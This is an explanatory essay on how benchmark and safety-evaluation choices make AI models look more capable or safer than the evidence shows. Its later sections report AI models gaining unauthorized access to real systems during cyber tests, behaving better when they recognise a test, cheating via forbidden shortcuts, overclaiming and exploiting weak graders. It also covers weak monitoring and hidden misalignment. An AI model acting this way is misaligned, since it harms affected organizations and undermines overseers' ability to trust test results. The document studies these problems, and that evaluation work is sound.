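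Suppose the check, like the invented grader described earlier, accepts 90 percent of correct outputs and 20 percent of incorrect ones. A user who takes the first accepted output in five attempts gets a correct one 46 percent of the time, an incorrect one 41 percent of the time, and otherwise gets no accepted output. Without a check, extra attempts don't help the user, and the success rate is 20 percent.

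Much office work has no cheap, reliable check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the headline figure is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace those evaluators with an AI judge. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent, so at least 65 percent of the projects the judge accepted did not meet the evaluators' standard. A client who used the judge to choose among five attempts would often get poor work.

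### The best of several scores

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 2 points, and reports the best score. On average, the highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will be about 3 points too high. The excess would be about 1 point with two versions and 4 points with 27.

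If the versions differ in true ability, part of the gain is real. If true ability also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average version, and half of that lead will be luck. Testing every version on the same questions reduces the inflation, because an easy set raises all the scores together. The surest remedy is to test the chosen version again on new questions and report only that result.

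The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one model. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results, which makes the score steadier. Reporting the best of the 16 runs would make the score too high.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena rates models using its users' votes, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could privately test several versions there and publish only one score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, in the lead-up to Meta's Llama 4 release. Meta had 16 more on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard.

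To see how much luck alone could change a score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

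Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Luck is less likely to explain that whole gap. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote, so a 38-point lead gives the higher-scoring version a 55 percent chance of beating the other. A small advantage with voters can therefore change a model's rank by many places.

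The study's simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't both describe the same family of models, because testing more versions can't lower the expected best score.

Private testing can also make a model better at pleasing Arena voters, because developers can train on the prompts that users submit to each version. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They found little benefit on other tasks. Unlike the inflation from luck, this gain would appear again in a retest on the Arena, but a buyer with different needs would learn very little from it.

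Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the Arena. In a public reply, the Arena's operators disputed the analysis and said that any developer could submit more models for testing. Equal access would be fairer to smaller developers, but the best of many scores would still be too high. Calculating the rating only from votes cast after the developer chose a model would solve that problem if the public model was the same version, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it was.

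The operators had already committed to showing models to voters at a consistent rate, in a policy they published in December 2024 after Singh's team asked about unequal treatment. In early 2025 the team still found large differences. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of votes, compared with 3.3 percent for the startup Reka. The researchers recommended that the operators permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time.

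### One scale for models that took different tests

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, which makes averages hard to compare. The table gives percentage scores from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November 2026. It leaves out tests for which Anthropic reported a related model's score instead.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
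|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | 74.6 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | 66.1 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 73.4 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
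| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 74.2 | 57.2 | — |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3 | 20.8 | — |
| RoboDojo (simulated robotics) | 64.9 | 29.8 | — |
| WANDR (web search) | 82.1 | — | — |
| **Average of all reported scores** | 66.9 | 52.8 | 62.4 |
| **Average on the seven shared benchmarks** | 67.7 | 60.0 | 62.4 |

Averaging each model's available scores puts Gemini almost 10 points ahead of Astra. On the seven benchmarks with scores for both, Gemini leads by only 2.4 points. Most of the apparent lead arises because three hard tests lower Astra's average but not Gemini's, which has no scores on them.

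The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines results from 41 benchmarks using a method from educational testing that compares students who took different exams. If models X and Y were both tested on benchmark B, their scores show which is stronger. If Y was also tested on benchmark C, its score there helps show how hard C is, and X can be placed on the same scale without being tested on C.

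Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are .08 and .21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

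Epoch AI fits the formula to the scores that exist and doesn't count missing results as zeros. This in effect assumes that a model would have done about as well on the missing benchmarks as its other results suggest. The assumption fails if developers leave out the tests their models do badly on, which Epoch acknowledges may happen. Epoch reduces the risk by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that report scores regardless of outcome. It also requires at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, coverage is patchier for smaller models because Epoch gives priority to frontier models.

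Four scores can still give a misleading result if they all come from one field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an overall index value of 166 for Astra, which performed like a 170 model in mathematics and a 164 model in software engineering. If only its mathematics scores had been available, its overall value would have been about 4 points too high. Epoch also uses the best score on each benchmark for a model with several effort settings, which can add a little of the selection effect described above.

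Epoch reports each value with a 90 percent credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 90 percent probability if the statistical model is right. The interval accounts for noise in the scores and uncertainty about each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch fixes the scale by setting them to 130 and 150. The other intervals describe each model's position relative to those two. The calculation treats a model's departures from its expected scores as independent. But a model that is unusually good at coding will probably beat its expected scores on several coding benchmarks, so its interval may be too narrow.

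### A 5-point lead and a doubled success rate

Epoch put Fable 5.2 at 174 on the index and GPT-6 Astra at 169 in the November 11, 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's figures for the same models on the Remote Labor Index are 41.3 and 20.8 percent. Fable seems to be 3 percent better by the first measure and about twice as good by the second.

The 3 percent is meaningless because the index has an arbitrary zero. The 5-point difference is meaningful, but its effect depends on the benchmark's slope. If Astra scores 20.8 percent on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope of .08, a model 5 points higher should score about 28 percent. With ARC-AGI's slope of .21, it should score about 43 percent. A slope of .20 reproduces the 41.3 percent, so the two pairs of figures are compatible, but nobody could have predicted the doubling from the index values alone. Two models are too few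 to show that freelance projects follow the formula.

Epoch says that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on its index. Lewis objects in *General capability* that the size of a step on the index depends on modeling assumptions, as it does for IQ scores. Epoch did find, when it launched the index, that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. That comparison is of little help with freelance work, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer. A model with a longer time horizon therefore need not complete more of these projects.

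The index may still be a good summary despite this contrast. It places Fable ahead, as the Remote Labor Index does, and because it combines 41 benchmarks, it should be less sensitive to the quirks of any one. But a model can lead the index without being good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work at Epoch, and none of them, including the two that led the index, met the standard for employees.

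### What an average leaves out

Structured interviews have an average validity of .42, but in one setting in ten their validity is expected to be below .18. Comparisons between AI models vary at least as much. In Anthropic's table, Fable leads Astra by an average of 12.6 points on the ten benchmarks with scores for both. The lead ranges from 2.4 points on chart reading to 35.1 on simulated robotics, with a standard deviation of 9.7, and is 10 points or less on six of the ten. Leaving out the robotics test, which Anthropic ran itself, lowers the average lead to 10.1 points.

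An average can also hide a benchmark on which the leading model loses. Fable beats Gemini by an average of 5.3 points across their seven shared benchmarks but trails it by 2.5 points on business workflows. A company that wants to automate invoices should care more about the workflow result than about the average.

Developers can take advantage of this variation when choosing which results to advertise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with scores of 98 percent on the fourth level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench. All three may be accurate, but readers could not tell from them that the same model fell short of the professional standard on almost four out of five freelance projects.

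In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in the model with the highest total score. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on their benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but they called it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable and left out government and real estate, so the total does not describe the whole economy.

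Some of the variation in scores between fields is noise. GDPx has about 19 tasks per field. If each task is graded pass or fail, a score of 50 percent on 19 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points. Psychologists have the same problem with small validity studies, so they subtract the variation expected from chance before estimating how much validity really differs between settings. An evaluator should do the same before telling a buyer that a model is weak in one field.

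The winner can even depend on how an evaluator combines results within a single benchmark. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 met 66.1 percent of the scoring criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 61.2 percent. But Opus leads 1800 to 1785 on the benchmark's Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons. A model can meet more criteria and still lose slightly more of the direct comparisons, for example if it wins by wide margins and loses by narrow ones.

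### Different tools, budgets and numbers of attempts

Scores can also differ because the models worked under different conditions. Between the launch of the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 and the Center for AI Safety's later update, the best result rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent. The newer models also had better elicitation, including software for operating graphical programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticized each piece of work, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The Center said this improved results. It also called the rise in the best result a direct measure of how fast the automation of remote work is advancing. Running an older model in the new setup would show how much of the rise came from the models themselves.

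The models' budgets also differed. The Center allowed $150 per project for Claude Fable 5, which scored 15.8 percent, and $50 for the other new models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 6.3 and 8.3 percent. Fable got more because its tokens (the small pieces of text that companies charge for) cost more, and a lower limit would have cut off too many projects. This is a sensible way to test what each model can do when money is not the main constraint, but a client with $50 to spend needs a test in which every model has the same budget.

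High scores may also require much more computation. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Reporting time or cost beside the score makes such comparisons easier to judge. OpenAI reported time for OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Astra's higher score therefore did not come from a longer run.

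Anthropic's table gives most scores at each model's highest available effort setting, but on FrontierCode, Fable ran at extra-high effort and Gemini at medium. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, the tasks differed from one company's models to another's, so readers can't tell from the published scores which model is better.

Safeguards can change which model answers a request. Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate it as a result. On the coding benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. A score that includes the weaker model's answers reflects what a customer would get but understates what Fable 5 could do without the safeguards.

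Combining results from many sources does not remove these differences. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the capabilities index, lists better infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons as future work.

Equal conditions can mean the same number of attempts or the same cost, and the choice may decide which model wins. Suppose one model succeeds on 50 percent of tasks at $25 per attempt, and another has a 20 percent chance on every task at $5 per attempt. The expensive model wins if each gets one attempt. But $25 per task buys five attempts from the cheap model, which then succeeds at least once 67 percent of the time. The cheap model is better for a user who has a cheap and reliable way to check the results, while a user who can't tell good work from bad is better off with the expensive one.

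## Which choices make an AI system look safer than the evidence shows?

The more a model is used, the more likely it is to cause harm at least once, just as an AI agent is more likely to succeed at least once when it gets more attempts. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 0.1 percent of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in 1,000 uses is 1 − .999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. In 10,000 uses it is more than 99.99 percent.

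A system's failure rate per use and its chance of failing at least once over the whole period of use can both be accurate, and the kind of harm determines which is more useful. If each failure does a little separate damage, as a rude reply does, the total damage grows in proportion to the number of failures, so the rate per use is a fair summary. If a single failure could be a disaster, people need to know the chance of at least one. A developer who gives them only the rate per use makes the system look safer than it is.

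### What counts as one case?

The 63 percent figure depends on the uses being independent. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1 percent because the model fails a tenth of the time on 1 percent of tasks and never on the rest. A public chatbot that receives 1,000 unrelated requests has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. But if each of many companies runs a single task 1,000 times, about 1 percent of them will have roughly 100 failures each, and the rest will have none.

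Evaluators also choose what to divide the failures by. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. If the runs were independent, a 95 percent interval would be about 11 to 35 percent. But they all came from one evaluation, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, so the 21 percent is weak evidence about other tests and weaker evidence about ordinary use.

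The denominator mattered far more in Anthropic's search for similar cases in its own records. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It later found a fourth among relevant transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many non-cyber evaluations and training runs, and found no other incidents as serious.

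Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, although the models behaved no better. A wide search helps find missed cases, but a failure rate should count only transcripts in which the model had a chance to break into something.

### What can a test with no failures rule out?

If a model fails 1 percent of the time, it will still pass 300 independent trials in a row about 5 percent of the time, since .99³⁰⁰ is .049. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For n trials without a failure, the limit is:

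upper limit = 1 − .05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, so the true rate may be much lower, but it could still be too high once the model is widely used.

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | more than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
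| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

An evaluator would need about 58,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses is below 5 percent.

Related test cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose an evaluator runs 30 scenarios ten times each and sees no failures. If all 300 runs were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 1 percent. If all ten runs of a scenario always have the same result, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 9.5 percent. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is .50, the usual formula for clustered data gives an effective sample size of 300/(1 + 9 × .50), or about 55, and a limit of about 5 percent.

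The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic reported the model's test results, describes an extreme case of related tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). One set consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, in which a model had the chance to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. If every variant of a scenario gave the same result, even thousands of runs without a failure would count as only three independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 63 percent. Anthropic said it left out the full results of this set because the model had often recognized the scenarios as tests.

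### Averaging severe harms with mild ones

Suppose evaluators rate the harm in 1,000 conversations with each of two chatbots, on a scale from 0 to 10. The first chatbot has 100 conversations rated 1, and the second has 10 rated 10. All the others are rated 0, so both chatbots have an average harm rating of 0.1. But if a 10 is a thousand times as bad as a 1, the second chatbot did a hundred times as much harm. The average is a fair measure of total harm only if the ratings are proportional to the harm they represent.

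Even a simple count of failures can hide severe ones when most test cases are easy. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 requests, of which 50 are difficult and potentially dangerous. A model fails 10 of the 50 and passes everything else, so its failure rate is 1 percent overall and 20 percent on the difficult requests. Adding another 1,000 easy requests that the model passes would halve the overall rate without making the model any safer.

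If difficult requests make up 0.1 percent of ordinary use, the expected failure rate is 0.02 percent, or 200 failures in a million uses. That figure is right for ordinary customers as a group. Someone who wants dangerous help will mostly send dangerous requests, so their failure rate would be closer to the 20 percent.

Pooling also lowers the upper limit on the failure rate. If the model passed all 1,000 requests, the formula for zero failures would give a limit of about 0.3 percent for the full set, but 5.8 percent for the 50 difficult requests alone. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the number of failures and trials separately for each level of severity.

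### Runs in which the model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, creates another set of unlike cases. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will have a lower failure rate in testing than in use. Consider an invented safety evaluation:

| Runs | Number of runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognized a test | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
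| Model did not recognize a test | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| All runs | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The pooled failure rate of 1 percent applies if, in four out of five uses, the model believes it is being tested. If it rarely believes this in ordinary use, 3 percent is a better starting point. If it believes this in a tenth of ordinary uses, reweighting the two groups gives a failure rate of 2.75 percent. Over 100 independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent at the 1 percent rate and 95 percent at the 3 percent rate. Meta-analysts faced the same problem when they combined studies of employers who had used a test to hire with studies of employers who hadn't.

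The 3 percent figure comes from six failures, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 6 percent. If recognition made no difference, six or more of the ten failures would fall in the smaller group less than 1 percent of the time, so the gap between the groups is probably not due to chance. But recognition may not be the cause. A model is more likely to recognize an outlandish scenario as a test than a routine coding task, and routine tasks may offer more chances for the kind of failure the evaluators counted. Evaluators can separate these explanations only by changing how much a task looks like a test while keeping the task itself the same.

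#### Sorting runs by what the model writes

The easiest way to sort runs is by whether the model writes that it may be in a test, but a model can recognize a test without writing about it. Suppose the model in the table writes nothing about the test in half of the 800 runs where it recognizes one, and that two of that group's four failures occur in those 400 runs. Evaluators who rely on the text will count the 400 runs as unaware and find 8 failures in 600 runs, a rate of 1.3 percent. They will miss most of the difference between the overall rate of 1 percent and the 3 percent rate in the runs where the model is actually unaware.

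Models can recognize an evaluation without saying so, and this is common enough to matter. In its summary of the Mythos 5 tests, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness significant and "not always verbalized". For one audit of its models, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model had not written that it was being evaluated, but warned that this precaution was far from enough.

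A model may also write about tests more often without thinking about them more. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's published findings, reports that comments about being tested rose by about 30 percent from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview in an automated audit. Anthropic attributed the rise more to extra refusals and new ways of wording them than to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

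#### How developers measure awareness

Anthropic therefore also looks in a model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of being tested. In about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests of Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. For newer models, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each transcript, and another model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the awareness appears connected to a concrete choice the tested model made.

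*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports from the system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on this measure in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The 43 percent can't be compared directly with the earlier 29 percent, because the newer measure requires a link to the model's choices. It also isn't the share of runs in which the model recognized a test, because a model that recognized one and carried on regardless should score below 6.

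The main complaint in cheema's post is that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior. The share of aware runs can't provide that estimate. Suppose an audit had a failure rate of 1 percent, and all the failures came from the 57 percent of runs that scored below 6 for awareness. The failure rate in those runs would be 1/.57, or about 1.8 percent, which is the highest rate that sorting the runs by score could show. The audit still wouldn't show how often the model would have failed in the other 43 percent if it had believed the work was real.

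Developers and evaluators have mostly responded by lowering their confidence rather than adjusting the numbers. Anthropic withheld the Haiku 4.5 results because it did not trust them to represent behavior in real situations. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results.

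#### Telling the model that it is in a test

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that did measure an effect on behavior. peralice gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior.

| Model | Shortcut rate without the line | Shortcut rate with the line |
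|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The task stayed the same, so a difference between tasks cannot explain why Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell by four fifths. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, so an adjustment estimated on Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's 34 percent rate without the extra line may still understate how often it would cheat in real work, because it may have suspected a test in some of those runs.

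peralice did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative and later retitled the post, having become less sure that the model was "very, very paranoid". The result comes from a single artificial task and an unusually blatant hint. Across the author's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. On a separate task that was not designed as a trap but had a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 did exploit the flaw. The author concluded that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement was confined to obvious traps. A safety score based mainly on such traps would then make Fable 5.2 look about three times as honest as Opus 5.5 when the two behave similarly elsewhere.

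Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is. A model that believes nothing around it is real may do things it would avoid in ordinary work, and testing would then overstate the risk. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its records, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. The same partner built the evaluations in all four incidents, so the incidents are not independent evidence about Claude.

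### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Evaluators typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model may receive billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge part of that gap by extracting more information from each test query. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. They call the chance that a single answer shows the behavior in question the query's elicitation probability. If a model receives n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and answers each once, then:

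chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If every probability is .001 and n is 1,000, this gives the 63 percent from the start of the section. In practice the probabilities vary enormously, and much of the risk often comes from a few queries. The researchers therefore had to forecast the largest probabilities among queries they had not tested.

They did this in four steps:

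1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in 100,000, for example, should reach.

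As a simplified example, suppose the line is drawn through two points. One test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least .01 percent, and one in 1,000 has at least .1 percent. The negative natural logarithm of the probability falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in a million will have a probability of about 5 percent. The forecast is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. If the .1 percent figure had been .05 percent, the forecast would be 1.4 percent, and if it had been .2 percent, the forecast would be 15 percent.

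#### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, using queries asking for information about dangerous substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method's forecasts came within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. Because many of these probabilities were tiny, the average absolute error was still below .02.

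The method did better on other questions. Its forecasts of the chance of at least one specified harmful answer, made from 1,000 test queries, were typically off by a factor of 20. Its forecasts of the share of queries that would produce the behavior with more than a chosen probability were typically off by a factor of 6 or 7. Its forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure developers.

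The researchers also used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's own data elsewhere. They varied the instructions a developer might give the model before use, and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer that any instructions would produce. The average error was .05, but it rose to .14 when no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would want a forecast. A model's choices on such questions may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

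#### What does the forecast assume about the tail?

Extending the line assumes that the highest scores keep following it beyond the test data. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all. The plots were often but not always roughly straight at the high end. If the line bends just beyond the last test query, the test data won't show it. METR's time horizon has the same weakness when its curve extends past the longest tasks. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries and have no uncertainty estimates.

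The method also assumes that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of queries, and acknowledged that adversaries adapt to a model and customers find new uses for it. Their largest test sets had 1,000 queries and their forecasts reached at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation, so a developer forecasting for billions of uses would have to extrapolate much further than they did.

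*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach. It estimates the risk of each query more efficiently, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the chance that the worst of n new queries will exceed a given level of risk. The researchers wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and used 30 percent of the 7,725 paraphrases to forecast risk in the rest. The forecasts were reliable, but this was an easier problem than forecasting real use. The unseen set was little more than twice the size of the tested set. Unless the researchers kept all paraphrases of a query in the same set, nearly every unseen query had a paraphrase among the tested ones.

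### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The hardest claim for developers to support is that a catastrophe is unlikely, because they have no catastrophes to count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could use its access to an organization's systems to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk to be low for its models as of July 2026. It based that judgment partly on an alignment assessment, which had found no severe and pervasive misalignment, and partly on a claim that the models were unlikely to be able to hide such misalignment.

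The strength of that argument depends on how often the assessment would detect severe misalignment if it existed. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, the assessment never raises a false alarm, and the result is clean.

| Chance that the assessment detects severe misalignment | Probability of severe misalignment after a clean result |
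|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

Repeating an assessment helps little if the model recognizes every run as a test or if the assessment doesn't cover the situations where the model misbehaves. The evaluator therefore needs evidence of how well the assessment detects misbehavior, for example from tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Those models are also a selected group, and their misbehavior may be easier to find than misbehavior that arises by accident.

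In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment that October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

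A reviewer can think a catastrophe is unlikely and still think the developer has not shown that it is unlikely. Similarly, an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can expect a failure rate far below 1 percent but be unable to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes in the review's wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

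Anthropic concedes some of the same points in its own documents. The *Risk Report* lists as limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, that models may be better at hiding their behavior, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

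If the risk is low mainly because the current models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion may not apply to the next model, no matter how many clean results the current ones produce. METR, which had much greater access to Anthropic's data, reached a similarly qualified judgment about a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

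## Is a doubtful correction better than none?

Researchers often know that a figure is too low without knowing by how much. Sackett and colleagues thought that hiring had narrowed the range of scores somewhat for many of the hiring methods they reviewed, but they did not trust the published corrections. They saw three options: gather the data for a proper correction, apply the published one although it was probably too large, or apply none and warn readers that the result was probably an underestimate. Gathering the data would be best, but it could take years.

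In the meantime, they followed what they call the principle of conservative estimation. An analyst with no sound basis for estimating range restriction makes no correction, especially if the restriction is probably small and the available correction might be far too large. They also chose a rating reliability of .60 over .52 partly on this principle, because .52 would give a larger correction.

Ones and Viswesvaran rejected the principle of conservative estimation. They repeated a point they had made with Frank Schmidt in 1996, that "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates", and argued that researchers should aim for accuracy. They also warned that an employer who hears that ability tests are weak may switch to games or emotional intelligence tests, which have little evidence behind them, or even to judging applicants by their faces, a method with no evidence to support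 it.

Whether underestimating a test's validity does harm depends on what the employer is choosing between. If an ability test is worth buying at a validity of .31, it is also worth buying at .35, so the lower estimate does no harm to an employer deciding only whether to buy it. But an employer choosing between that test and a work sample with a validity of .33 would pick the work sample if the ability test's validity were estimated at .31, and the ability test if it were estimated at .35. Understating one method's validity makes the others look better by comparison, which is why Bobko and colleagues objected to a ranking that mixes corrected and uncorrected values.

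Schoen takes a third position in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, that using corrected validities in selection at all is dubious. Schoen argues that range restriction is part of the real world, so correcting for it departs from that world. Sackett and colleagues replied that an employer needs to know how well a method will work among applicants, a point on which they and their critics agree.

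### When would Sackett and colleagues correct?

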